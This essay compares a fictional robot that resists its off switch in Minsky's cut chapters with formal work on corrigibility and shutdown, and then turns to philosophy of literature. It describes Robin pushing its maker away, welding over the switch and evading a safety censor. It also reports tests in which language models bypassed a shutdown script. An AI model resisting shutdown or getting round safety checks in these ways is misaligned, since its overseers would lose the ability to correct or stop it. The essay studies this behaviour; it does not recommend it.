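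Harrison and the editor at Warner Books cut two of Minsky's chapters because they thought the chapters would slow the story down. Minsky firmly disagreed at the time, but later decided they had been "thoroughly right". Clive Davidson, however, complained in the Guardian that the robot's intelligence came together too easily to be credible, and blamed the cut. The missing chapters are mostly about things going wrong, which takes up a lot of pages and does little for a thriller. Minsky later released them, and MIT's *A Minsky Bibliography* lists them among his papers.

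### The chess game and the wrecked laboratory

The missing chapters take place in June and July 2024. Brian and his friend Ben are testing Robin, a robot whose limbs branch like a tree into thousands of tiny fingers. Each repair Brian makes causes another fault. When he forbids Robin to do the same thing twice, it can't cross the room, because every step has to differ from all the steps before.

Ben then plays chess against Robin, which stops before its first move. The process that sets Robin's priorities has given top priority to itself. Brian limits every process to 1 per cent of the robot's time, so this one makes 99 copies of itself. A supervising program, the "B-brain", detects that the chess has stopped and sets a new overriding goal of letting nothing interfere with the game. Robin now spends all its time imagining obstacles to chess. When Brian reaches for the off switch, Robin pushes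 him away and cuts his arm. His second attempt succeeds only because Robin is so busy writing programs to defend itself that its arm moves too slowly to see.

Ben immediately sees that Robin resists because it couldn't play chess if it were off. It has no grudge against Brian, and nobody told it to protect itself. HAL had resisted disconnection earlier, in the film *2001*, but HAL also says that it is afraid. Minsky, who had advised the film-makers, left the fear out of the chess scene.

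Ben suggests Asimov's rule against injuring people, so Brian installs a censor, a program that blocks any action that might hurt someone. When he comes back from lunch, Robin has welded a metal plate over the switch and wired the switch to a high-voltage line. The censor had stopped Robin from wiring the exposed switch but no longer treated the switch as dangerous once the plate covered it. Brian then lets the censor use all of Robin's reasoning so that Robin can't outwit it, and the censor starts to foresee accidents as well. Robin blunts the tools, punches holes in the plastic bags and cuts the cables into short pieces. It welds all the hard objects together, because someone might use one as a club, and finally welds down the welder.

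A few days later, Ben asks Robin about a robbery. Robin replies that it has made an important discovery but can't tell him, because the answer might disappoint him and cause him pain. Ben protests that he will suffer more if he doesn't hear it. Either choice now breaks the rule, so Robin deletes the file that caused the conflict. It can't prove that any of its other files won't cause pain, so it deletes everything, including itself. Brian concludes that "simple commandments just don't work, once machines become as smart as this."

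### How the characters repair the robot

Brian's surgeon, Dr Snaresbrook, thinks Robin has a "Hamlet syndrome" of too much thought before action. She explains that animals rarely get stuck between eating and sleeping because separate brain centres handle different needs and a built-in system settles conflicts between them. Brian proposes to copy these centres from his own brain into Robin without understanding how they work. To map them, Snaresbrook has to put Brian through extremes of cold, hunger, rage and pain. With the copied centres, Robin learns what hurts, then how to predict what would hurt other people, and the breakdowns stop. When one process tries to delete something, the processes that need it now resist.

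Brian adds programs that invent new programs, and in a couple of days Robin does the equivalent of 55 years of thinking. Then it freezes again. Brian, who understands perhaps a tenth of what is now inside it, reaches for the switch to restore an older copy, and Robin asks him not to. It explains that it has locked its goals away where it can't change them, because it was afraid that if it went on learning, its values might change until everything it now thinks good would seem bad.

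The last repair is a "superego", Freud's term for the part of the mind that holds a person's ideals. It consists of values copied from Brian, linked to pride and shame, and stored where Robin can hardly change them. Snaresbrook objects that almost no evidence supports the theory. Robin asks permission, announces that it will install the superego "right now", and the chapter ends.

Minsky could make the copied instincts work by writing that they did, and he stopped before showing what the superego does. The superego also solves a different problem from the one in the chess game. Fixed values would make Robin more predictable, but any mistake copied from Brian's values would be hard to correct.

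### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether a robot could have a reason of its own to leave the switch alone. Their robot tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action worth u to her, where u may be positive or negative, and it has three options:

- **Act** at once and bypass the switch, which yields u.
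- **Switch itself off**, which yields 0.
- **Defer**, which means telling her the plan and waiting while she either allows it or switches the robot off.

We assume for now that she knows u and always chooses correctly. She allows the action if u is positive and stops it if u is negative, so deferring yields the larger of u and 0, written max(u, 0). The robot doesn't know u, so it compares the options by their average value, weighted by probability and written E[ ]. Acting is worth E[u], switching off is worth 0, and deferring is worth E[max(u, 0)].

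Since max(u, 0) is never less than u and never less than 0, deferring is never the worse choice. It is strictly better than both alternatives if the robot thinks that u could be positive or negative. For example, let u be +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, because the person will prevent the loss. This holds only if her decision depends on u. If a faulty fuse cut the power at random half the time, waiting would be worth half of 2, so the robot should act at once.

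Real people make mistakes. If she chooses wrongly with probability e, she allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

Deferring beats acting only when e is below 0.4, which is also the probability that the robot would do harm by acting. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the robot should defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 99 per cent sure of its plan will defer only to someone who errs less than 1 per cent of the time. As robots get better at judging what people want, they become harder to stop unless people's judgement improves too. The robot also has to estimate e, and it may underrate the person.

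A robot is sometimes right not to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

A designer could make a robot more willing to defer by making it more doubtful, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies is less useful because it can't tell which action to propose. The loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff. A robot that is too sure of itself has little reason to obey a person it considers irrational, while one that is too unsure keeps asking and gets little done.

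### Why the chess robot gains nothing by waiting

Robin has no doubt that the chess game should go on. If the game is worth 10 to Robin, carrying on is worth 10, and waiting for Brian's decision is worth 10 × (1 − e), where e is the chance that he switches Robin off. Waiting is never worth more than carrying on, and it is worth less if there is any chance that Brian presses the switch. Brian's hand moving towards the switch is good evidence that something is wrong, but it can't change Robin's estimate of the game's value because Robin is already certain of it.

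Doubt alone wouldn't have saved Brian's arm, however. If Robin had been unsure only about which opening to play, it would still have pushed him away. The robot in the game, by contrast, is trying to serve a person and is unsure what she wants. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the result depends on an AI that is already trying to optimise a person's values, and getting an AI to do that is itself an unsolved problem.

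Even a robot with the right aim and the right doubts may do better by disabling its switch. Suppose it could do that, read the person's diary to find out what u is, and only then decide. This would be worth 6 however often she made mistakes, while deferring to her is worth 6 − 10e. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty, which doesn't arise in their game because the robot can learn about u only from her decision.

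The robot may also know things she doesn't. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. The formula above suggests why. If she can't see what makes the plan good or bad, she will often choose wrongly, however sensible she is. If she does no better than a coin toss, deferring is worth only 1.

### Corrigibility

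Corrigibility is an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the idea in *Corrigibility* (2015), a year before the off-switch game. They also required the system to avoid deceiving or manipulating its programmers, to repair a broken safety measure or at least report it, and to make any new system it builds corrigible too.

"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) tries to define a goal for a machine with a shutdown button. The simplest design gives the machine points for its normal work while the button is unpressed, and points for shutting down once it is pressed. The hard part is choosing how many points to give for shutting down. If the work is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 3, the machine has a reason to keep people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 20, it has a reason to get the button pressed, and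 might do something alarming so that people press it. At exactly 10 it has no reason to do either, but the value of its work keeps changing, so a fixed reward for shutting down won't stay equal to it.

Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's co-authors, proposed giving the machine compensation that adjusts automatically, so that it always values being shut down exactly as much as carrying on. Soares and colleagues showed that a machine built this way won't give up any of its normal work merely to change the chance that its shutdown button is pressed, but they also found that it can behave very oddly.

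In their example, the machine gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The machine would then keep running only after heads, so continuing would always be worth 10, and the compensation would make a shutdown worth 10 as well. The machine therefore builds the arm, even though it has no effect on the coin.

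The machine also won't make any effort to ensure that the equipment it builds obeys the button. If it writes software for a fleet of bulldozers, and a version that ignores the shutdown signal is a little quicker to write, it will choose that one. The bulldozers may do terrible damage after someone presses the button, but the compensation makes up for the loss in the machine's score. Soares and colleagues found no goal that met all their requirements, and left the problem "wide-open".

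They also rejected the obvious fix of penalising the machine for deceiving people or blocking the button, comparing it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. A machine with a reason to resist will search for forms of resistance that the penalty doesn't cover. The scene with Robin's metal plate, written 23 years earlier, is a good example. The censor blocked one dangerous action, and Robin reached the same result in two steps that the censor allowed.

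### What a wrong sign can do

Soares and colleagues doubted that uncertainty about goals would be enough to make a machine accept being switched off, because the machine can still be wrong about how to resolve that uncertainty. Carey (2017) expressed a similar worry as a calculation in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the theory behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to learn a person's goals and serve them.

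Carey's robot can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is also an independent 10 per cent chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, which makes the robot value the −50 outcome at +54. If a person tells the faulty robot to stop, it learns which of the two cases it is in. But it values the risky action at either 2 or 54, both more than the safe action's 1, so it ignores her.

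In 5 per cent of cases, the robot is faulty and the risky action is disastrous, which reduces the average score by 2.5. The other cases can't make up for this, because none of them scores more than 2. If the robot's program forces it to obey a shutdown order, the person can tell it to choose the safe action and switch it off if it does anything else. This scores 1 whenever the robot works properly, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the place where the order takes effect, it will take that route, and the losses will return.

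People need an off switch most when their other precautions have failed, so it shouldn't depend on those precautions working. Carey recommended a small shutdown module, simple enough for someone to verify, that can override the rest of the system and that the system has no reason to remove. This recommendation fits Minsky's chapters better than the off-switch game does, because Brian's early troubles with Robin come from programming errors, often in a part he has just repaired. The robot in the game has no errors in its program.

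The later paper *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL robot will shut down when it should if four demanding conditions hold: the robot has learned the person's values, it controls whether it shuts down, it knows everything the person has observed, and the person never asks it to stop when continuing would be better.

### Thornley's theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems that cover a wider range of agents than the 2015 paper did. They rest on stated conditions, such as that an agent's preference between two options doesn't change when a third becomes available. Roughly, they are:

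1. An agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it.
2. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
3. A patient agent will accept a cost now to control the button later, and a more patient agent will accept a higher cost.

The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to avoid being switched off. If an agent values each day's work at 90 per cent of the previous day's, all its work from tomorrow onwards is worth nine times today's. At 99 per cent, it is worth 99 times today's. If someone is certain to press the button tonight, the second agent will give up to eleven times as much as the first to prevent it. Developers want patient agents because long projects require patience. *The Law of Stop* (2026), on the governance of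 AI agents, also stresses that the qualities that make an agent useful can strengthen its reasons to interfere with the button.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes a way to keep agents from resisting shutdown. An agent with complete preferences can lack a preference between two outcomes only if it values them exactly equally, so the smallest improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. People's preferences aren't always complete. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

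Thornley wants to train agents that have preferences only between "lives" of equal length. Such an agent might try to make as many paperclips as possible in whatever time it has, but it wouldn't give up a single paperclip to get more time. If Robin had been trained this way, it would have tried to win the chess game without trying to keep the game going. The training method gives an agent less reward if it keeps choosing lives of the same length, so the agent learns to choose between lengths at random. The method has worked well on simple agents in small simulated worlds.

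### Objections and recent tests

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that agents trained this way give up too much. In one simulated world, an agent collects coins for two steps, or for five if it first presses a button that extends the game. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collects more coins. An agent trained by Thornley's method presses it only about half the time, and would do so even if the extra time were worth a thousand coins. Thornley can reply that the guarantee requires this, because an agent that will work to get more time has a reason to resist shutdown.

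Thorstad also argues that Thornley's first theorem is about agents that nobody has asked to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat the things it finds on walks than leave them, but it drops them when told to. Similarly, an AI might prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, either because it cares about people's wishes or because the request is evidence of danger. Minsky's chess scene fits this objection. Earlier in the day, Brian interrupts the robot several times by saying "Robin, stop!", and it stops. At the chessboard, he reaches for the switch without giving an order. An order might have worked, although by then Robin had stopped answering Ben.

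Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that resembles the chess scene. They gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems, and partway through told them that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, bypassed the script and continued between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the researchers told it that this instruction took priority over every other. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining exactly how to allow the shutdown.

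The tests used models from 2025, and only some maths problems were at stake. The results fit Minsky's idea that an unfinished task can be enough to make a machine resist, but they also fit Thorstad's view that a clear request usually works. Testing one kind of task can't settle the question. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a way to turn any record of an agent's work into a shutdown test, which should let researchers try many more kinds.

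*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) aims for better guarantees by ranking a small set of separate values strictly above the agent's task. These include keeping the off switch working, being truthful and preferring reversible actions. The agent doesn't have to be uncertain about its goals. The paper proves that such an agent is corrigible in a version of the off-switch game where the person and the machine each see only part of the situation. Brian's censor also outranked Robin's other goals, but it wrecked the laboratory because Brian had defined harm badly. A rule in favour of reversible actions would at least have discouraged the welding.

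*Corrigibility Transformation* describes a method that can be applied to any goal, including a bad one, so it doesn't require an AI that already wants to serve people. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a machine helping a person, and so combines the uncertainty in the off-switch game with the incomplete preferences in Thornley's proposal.

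Nobody has established which of these models describes the AI systems that companies train. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that agents usually treat their goal as settled, as Robin does, in which case the off-switch game's reassuring result doesn't apply to them. It also mentions a rival view, associated with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that training which rewards deference could make corrigibility stable.

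### Comparing the chapters with the theorems

Minsky's chapters anticipated more of this research than the chess game and the metal plate. Soares and colleagues begin their paper with the problem behind Robin's fear of learning. A machine judges a proposed change to its goals by the goals it has now, so it will usually judge the change to be bad. They cite a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro for this, but Robin had already given the same reason in 1992. Robin's self-erasure also resembles the behavior of the machine that is too keen on its own shutdown, although Robin's aim is to avoid all risk of harm.

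None of Minsky's characters thinks of making Robin unsure whether its goal is the right one. Brian adds rules, supervisors, instincts and finally a set of values that Robin can hardly change. The chapters show many ways a robot can go wrong but give no reason why it would want its switch to work. The off-switch game gives a reason and shows when that reason no longer holds. A reader could not work out the threshold of 0.4 from the story, or learn from it that a more knowledgeable robot needs a more reliable supervisor.

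The theorems simplify much of what gives Brian trouble. In the off-switch game, the robot starts with an aim that its designers chose, whereas Robin's determination to protect the chess game comes from its own supervising program, which was trying to fix a fault. In most of the models, switching off is also a single, well-defined event. Soares and colleagues admit that it is hard to define for a machine halfway through constructing a building, since stopping the heavy machinery at once might endanger people nearby.

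The models also don't handle persuasion well. Robin resists the switch by force during the chess game, which counts as preventing shutdown under any of the theorems. The next time Brian is about to restore an old copy, Robin only says "please don't" and adds that it would hate it too. Brian never presses the switch. Thornley notes that an agent is resisting shutdown if it avoids it by manipulating its user, but not if it avoids it by satisfying the user, and that the difference depends partly on what people prefer. Robin's plea could be manipulation, or it could be honest information about what the switch would destroy, which Brian needs in order to choose well. He understands about a tenth of Robin's programs and has no way to tell which it is.

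## What novels can convey that is hard to state formally

Minsky could write Robin's "please don't" without having to define manipulation. Readers may feel they learn something from the scene, but philosophers disagree about whether literature gives people knowledge and, if so, what kind.

### The dispute over literary knowledge

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives novels a large role in ethics. Her essay collection *Love's Knowledge* (1990) defends a view of ethical understanding that involves emotion as well as intellect and gives priority to perceiving particular people and situations. One of her examples is Henry James's *The Ambassadors*, in which Lambert Strether travels to Paris to bring a young man home to his mother. Strether begins to doubt the errand because the young man seems to have changed for the better. A rule about keeping promises would require him to finish the errand,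 but it would not help him notice such a change.

Rohan Maitzen explains in *Martha Nussbaum and the Moral Life of Middlemarch* that Nussbaum finds the philosophical importance of novels in their form and prose style, not in any theories they discuss. On this view, James's long, hesitant sentences make readers practise the kind of attention that Strether needs, and a summary leaves out that practice.

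In *Understanding*, Catherine Elgin (1993) proposes a different mechanism, which she calls exemplification. A thing exemplifies a feature if it has the feature and also refers to it, as a tailor's swatch does with the colour and weave of a cloth. Light from a torch travels at a constant speed, but shining a torch doesn't make this noticeable. The Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 did, by comparing light that travelled in different directions. Elgin thinks fiction can do the same for features of human life. In *War and Peace*, Pierre Bezukhov sincerely resolves to reform but never does, so a reader who assumed that sincere resolutions always show in behaviour has to reconsider.

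Elgin holds that understanding includes more than true sentences, for example a sharper eye for distinctions and a better sense of which questions to ask. She doesn't claim that novels prove things. Briesen notes that Elgin gives art the same aims as science, but only because she takes those aims to be broader than people usually assume. Elgin also offers a test of whether readers can apply what they notice in a work to things outside it, and the moral absolutes of cowboy films fail that test.

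Jerome Stolnitz made the best-known case against literary knowledge in a 1992 article, "On the Cognitive Triviality of Art". Scientists and historians have ways of establishing truths, he argued, but talk of a "method of artistic truth" hardly makes sense. He then looked for a truth in *Pride and Prejudice*. The novel shows pride and prejudice keeping two attractive people apart in Regency Hertfordshire, but Jane Austen made those people up. Without the place and period, the lesson becomes "Stubborn pride and ignorant prejudice keep attractive people apart", which is about the real world but already familiar. It is also unclear whether this is supposed to happen always, which is false, or only sometimes, which is trivial.

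Iris Vidmar (2019), in *Literature and Truth*, replies that readers should come away from the novel understanding how prejudice distorts someone's judgement and how pride then stops her from reviewing it, rather than with either sentence. Vidmar also treats novels as a kind of testimony. Austen watched people closely and reported what she saw, and readers can use their own experience to decide how far to trust her. This answers Stolnitz well in Austen's case, but it helps less with novels about machine minds, which neither authors nor readers had observed.

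The British philosopher Peter Lamarque thinks both sides look for the wrong thing. In *Literature and the Nugget of Knowledge*, an interview by Arthur Cools and Leen Verheyen (2019), he agrees that people learn facts from novels and that great novels explore deep matters, but he denies that truth makes them valuable as literature. For example, the claim that people are crushed by authorities they can't understand may be a good interpretation of Kafka's *The Trial*. The claim is false of human life in general, but that doesn't make the novel worse. Lamarque also holds that form and content are inseparable when someone reads a work as literature. He and Nussbaum therefore agree that a summary loses something important, though she thinks it loses knowledge and he thinks it loses an experience.

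John Gibson (2009), in *Literature and Knowledge*, adds that a lesson counts as coming from a work only if it is in the work. A student who reads Plato's *Symposium* and says it taught them some Attic Greek has missed the point. Likewise, if readers have to turn a novel's theme into a claim and then test it, they have supplied most of the knowledge themselves. This is a serious problem for a theory of literature. It matters less to someone who wants to learn about machines, who can use a good idea from either the novelist or the reader if there is some reason to believe it.

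### *Permutation City* and the dust theory

Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) is about "Copies", software simulations of people who live in simulated surroundings. In a scene that Egan reproduces in his synopsis of *Permutation City*, the computer saves effort by working out in detail only what a Copy is looking at. The main character, Paul Durham, experiments on a Copy of himself. The Copy counts from one to ten while the computer changes how it calculates the successive states of his brain:

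1. It calculates them in the usual order.
2. It jumps to the state ten seconds ahead, then calculates the earlier ones backwards.
3. It scatters the calculation among different times and places, in no particular order.

The Copy notices no difference, and each time he experiences an ordinary count. Durham eventually concludes that the computer is unnecessary. The universe contains a vast number of events, which he thinks of as dust. His argument, the dust theory, runs roughly like this:

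1. A Copy's experience depends only on the pattern that its states form.
2. The pattern is the same wherever, whenever and in whatever order the states occur.
3. Among all the events in the universe, some match any given pattern.
4. So every possible mind exists in the dust, along with the world it perceives, whether or not anybody runs it on a computer.

In *The Dust Theory*, a list of questions and answers that he posted in 2007, Egan agreed that the experiments prove nothing. The Copy's memories at the end follow from its state at the start, so it will report an ordinary count however the computer did the calculation. The report is certain whether or not the order matters, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes's rule is exactly 1. Durham's Copy sees this too, but can't help feeling that the experiments are worth doing.

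The backward run has another problem. Egan acknowledged that a computer almost certainly couldn't find the state of a simulated brain ten seconds ahead without calculating thousands of states in between. He ignored this because he expected further complications to drive readers away. But if the computer must first calculate the ten seconds forwards to find the last state, the Copy may have its experience then, and the backward run may only be a replay. Egan suggested a workable version, in which the computer first calculates the ten seconds in a code too obscure for any observer to read. A sceptic can still say that the Copy had its experience during the coded run.

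Philosophers had already discussed something like the third premise. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them. John Searle said in the early 1990s that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the right structure.

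A rock can run a traffic light's program in this sense. Suppose the light goes red, green, amber, red, and the sun warms the rock to 20, 21, 22 and 23 degrees in four successive hours. If 20 and 23 degrees stand for red, 21 for green and 22 for amber, the rock has gone through the whole sequence. Different labels would make it go through any other sequence. Putnam and Searle used results like this against the view that having a mind consists in running the right program. If rocks run every program, that view implies that rocks have every kind of mind. Putnam and Searle thought this conclusion absurd, but Durham more or less accepts it.

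David Chalmers replied in "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996) that a program also specifies what would happen in cases that never arise. A real traffic light would have turned red if a pedestrian had pressed the button in the second hour. The labels on the rock don't cover that case, because somebody chose them to fit four temperatures that had already occurred. Chalmers found that this requirement is too weak for programs that take no input, since any object containing a clock and a dial can meet it. So he also required the parts of the program's state to correspond to separate parts of the object, and those parts to affect one another as the program specifies. Unlike a rock, a computer that simulates a brain can meet this condition.

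Chalmers's reply defeats the dust theory only if a mind needs states that really cause other states. Egan anticipated this objection and answered that causation is nothing more than correlation between states. The dust theory depends mainly on this assumption. In every one of Durham's experiments, a computer still produces each of the Copy's states from another state, whereas in the dust no state is produced by anything. So someone can take all the experiments at face value and still reject the last step, because Durham never tried removing the causes.

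Egan himself doesn't take the theory very seriously. If every arrangement of dust that contained an observer were real, he argues, observers in chaotic surroundings would outnumber those in orderly ones by billions to one, yet our universe is very orderly. Someone who began 99 per cent sure of the theory would start with odds of 99 to 1 in its favour. If the theory makes an orderly world a billion times less likely than its rivals do, observing one lowers those odds to about 1 in 10 million. The argument depends on counting observers in an infinite collection, and whether that can be done sensibly is disputed.

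Readers have found the theory hard to stop thinking about. In *Getting Over Dust Theory*, a LessWrong post, a reader still haunted by it more than a year later asked whether Egan's dismissal of it was rational. In a 2000 mailing-list message, Hal Finney was bothered that personal experience leads the character to the theory. Finney had forgotten the details, but the complaint is reasonable. Egan can give Durham any experience he likes, and readers follow the count from one to ten from the Copy's point of view. The scene would be far less convincing if it were told by a technician watching the numbers appear in random order, although the evidence would be the same.

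Stolnitz's charge of triviality does not hold for *Permutation City*, because its four-step argument is far from banal. But the argument can be stated in four lines, so the novel does little to support Nussbaum's claim that some insights need the form of a novel.

### Rearing a mind in *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*

Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) fits Nussbaum's view better. Ana, a former zookeeper retrained as a software tester, joins Blue Gamma, a company that sells "digients", digital creatures that live in a virtual world and have to learn almost everything. The company fails and most owners lose interest, but Ana spends years raising a digient called Jax.

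Late in the story, a company wants software with common sense and judgement but doesn't want to spend years raising it. Ana thinks this is impossible because, in a passage that Gizmodo quotes, common sense gained from twenty years in the world takes twenty years to create, since "experience is algorithmically incompressible".

The phrase comes from mathematics. A sequence is incompressible if no description of it is much shorter than the sequence itself. A short program can print a million digits of π, so those digits compress very well. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly doesn't, because there are far fewer short descriptions than there are possible records. Fewer than one in 500 sequences of a given length have a description at least ten bits shorter than the sequence.

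But incompressibility limits how short a description can be, not how quickly someone can acquire it. Anybody can copy a file of a million coin tosses in a moment, and in the novella Blue Gamma trains a few digients and sells copies of them. So even if experience were incompressible, that would show at most that somebody has to have it once. Much of experience is also clearly repetitive. A child learns very little from a thousandth breakfast, for example. Ana's remark is a hypothesis about learning, and the mathematical term makes it sound better established than it is.

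The novella's length makes the hypothesis more persuasive. A reader can agree that raising a mind takes years without thinking about what those years involve. Chiang shows Ana looking for playmates for Jax, worrying about his schooling, and trying to keep him running as the software around him goes out of date. *The Everyday Life of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an article in Science Fiction Studies, argues that intelligence and friendship in the story grow out of this slow build-up of ordinary experience. If so, a one-page version would leave out the experience for which Ana says there is no shortcut.

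A blog review, *The Lifecycle of Software Objects by Ted Chiang* (2025), calls the novella worth reading but questions whether its extra length is fully justified. Chiang also compresses time. Gary K. Wolfe's review in Locus (2010) describes how the novella alternates between short dramatic scenes and a reporting voice that often resembles a corporate timeline, so a year can pass in a paragraph. In any case, the novella's length is not evidence that real machines would need rearing.

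Language models provide some actual evidence, and much of it goes against Ana's view. Companies train them in months, mostly on text, without raising them as Ana raised Jax, yet they can hold a conversation, solve unfamiliar problems and show a good deal of common sense.

The amount of text used to train language models partly supports Ana's view. A person who hears 15,000 words a day hears about 110 million in twenty years. In 2024 Meta trained its model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is as much as 100,000 such people would hear in that time. The people who wrote those words had already spent years in the world. So the claim that each artificial mind needs twenty years of its own experience is false, but the weaker claim that somebody has to have the experiences could still be true. Ana also wanted judgement that people could trust with an important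 decision, and it is still unclear whether a model can get that from reading.

The models are irrelevant to the moral half of the story. Wolfe says Chiang examines what it means to create sentient beings "whose entire universe is a market commodity". If a digient can suffer, Blue Gamma's bankruptcy is a disaster for it, no matter how quickly it learned to talk.

### Corrigibility in Harms's essays and in *Red Heart*

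Max Harms has presented one idea in both essays and a novel. He has been a researcher at MIRI since 2017 and also writes science fiction, according to MIRI's page *Max Harms*. In June 2024 he published a series of essays on "corrigibility as singular target", introduced in *0. CAST* (2024). His novel *Red Heart* followed in 2025.

Most earlier researchers gave a machine a task and then tried to make it accept correction. Harms thinks the task will keep giving the machine reasons to resist correction, so he wants corrigibility to be its only goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes an AI whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control it. Such an AI might still look for a cure for cancer, but only because those people had asked it to.

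In a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, Harms said that nobody knows which side would win in an AI that is 99 per cent corrigible and 1 per cent interested in paperclips. A short calculation shows why the 1 per cent can win. Suppose the AI's score is 0.99 × C + 0.01 × P, where C is 1 if it obeys and 0 if it escapes, and P is the number of paperclips it makes. If it obeys and makes none, it scores 0.99. If it escapes, it scores 0.01 × P, which is higher once P exceeds 99. Halving its interest in paperclips only raises the threshold to 199, so the AI escapes unless something limits P.

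In the novel *Red Heart*, Chen Bai, an American spy, works on a secret Chinese project to build an AI called Yunna, and his official job is to make sure she is aligned. *I Read Red Heart and I Heart It*, a review on LessWrong, describes a scene in which Bai says something embarrassing to Yunna and asks her not to tell her principal, the man she answers to. Yunna replies that she will tell him both what Bai said and that he tried to keep it secret.

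A reader of the essays could infer this from the requirement that a corrigible AI keep its principal informed, but probably wouldn't think of it. The definition mentions only an AI and its principal, while the scene adds a third person, who discovers that nobody can confide in Yunna. This is a strong example of what Elgin calls exemplification. The scene also avoids the usual problem with fiction about machines, because readers have to judge Bai's embarrassment, which they know from their own lives.

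The essays' main claim came across less well. The same reviewer called corrigibility a nice property for an AI to have, but thought it as hard to instil as any other value. A commenter replied that thinking of it as "a property" was misleading, because Harms's strategy needs corrigibility to be the AI's only top-level goal. The reviewer was enthusiastic about the novel but had apparently missed this point, which separates Harms from earlier researchers.

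The reviewer's doubt about training is fair, and the novel can do little to resolve it. According to the overview in *0. CAST*, the essays discuss how developers might get corrigibility with existing methods, but in the novel most of that work is over when the story begins. In *A review of Red Heart, the new alignment novel by Max Harms*, a friend of Harms found Yunna believable largely because she is so humanlike, and would have liked to see more of how she developed from something like ChatGPT. The Bayesian Investor Blog's review of *Red Heart* (2025) calls the book a decent depiction of how corrigibility would work if people implemented it well, but no substitute for more rigorous technical writing.

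Harms makes modest claims for the novel. He told 80,000 Hours that many readers would give up on a dry academic paper, but that people can hand a story to their grandmother. He hoped readers would find corrigibility exciting, but cared more that they thought hard about it. His method is to choose an interesting premise and then follow what would realistically happen, so the premise itself can still be chosen to suit the plot. He began with a Chinese spy in an American project, found it boring because it resembled his daily life, and swapped the countries. He also admits that the Chinese government isn't nearly worried enough about AI safety to build an AI like Yunna.

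He has much more control over what readers conclude when he speaks for himself. In the interview he called his own proposal "extremely dangerous" and didn't recommend that anyone pursue it. He meant *Red Heart* as a criticism of arms races, and worried that some readers would take a thriller about a secret Chinese AI as a reason to race.

### Time, conflicting values and unfinished concepts

Novels can show gradual change better than formal models can. In Chiang's novella, Ana becomes responsible for a digient named Jax for life without ever deciding to. She takes a job, keeps Jax when the company closes, and spends a few more evenings a week with him. A modeller could represent her attachment as a number that rises over the years, but would have to know in advance to measure attachment. The off-switch game doesn't model time at all, whereas Minsky's cut chapters follow Robin through weeks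 of repairs.

A story can also present several values at once before anyone has ranked them. Near the end of the novella, Jax and his friends are stranded on a virtual platform that almost everyone has left. A company that makes sexual companions offers to pay for the move to a new platform in return for copies of some digients. Ana could help raise the money by taking a job that requires her to wear a drug patch, which would make her love the digients she trains. Derek, who is in love with Ana, owns a digient called Marco, who is willing to accept the company's offer. Derek has to weigh Marco's wishes against his inexperience, Jax's isolation and Ana's freedom.

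The usual formal treatment would give each consideration a weight and add up the scores. Derek doesn't know the weights, and he finds out what he cares about partly by choosing. It is also unclear how to score Marco's consent, since nobody has settled when a digient counts as an adult. Readers who disagree with Derek's decision to let Marco go will see which consideration they had been treating as decisive.

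Fiction can also express an idea that its author can't yet define. Egan felt that something was wrong with the pure dust theory but couldn't say exactly what. So he ended *Permutation City* with a struggle between the people of an artificial universe and creatures that evolved inside a simulation those people run. The creatures' own account of their world excludes creators. Thirteen years later, Egan still couldn't say precisely what bothered him about the theory.

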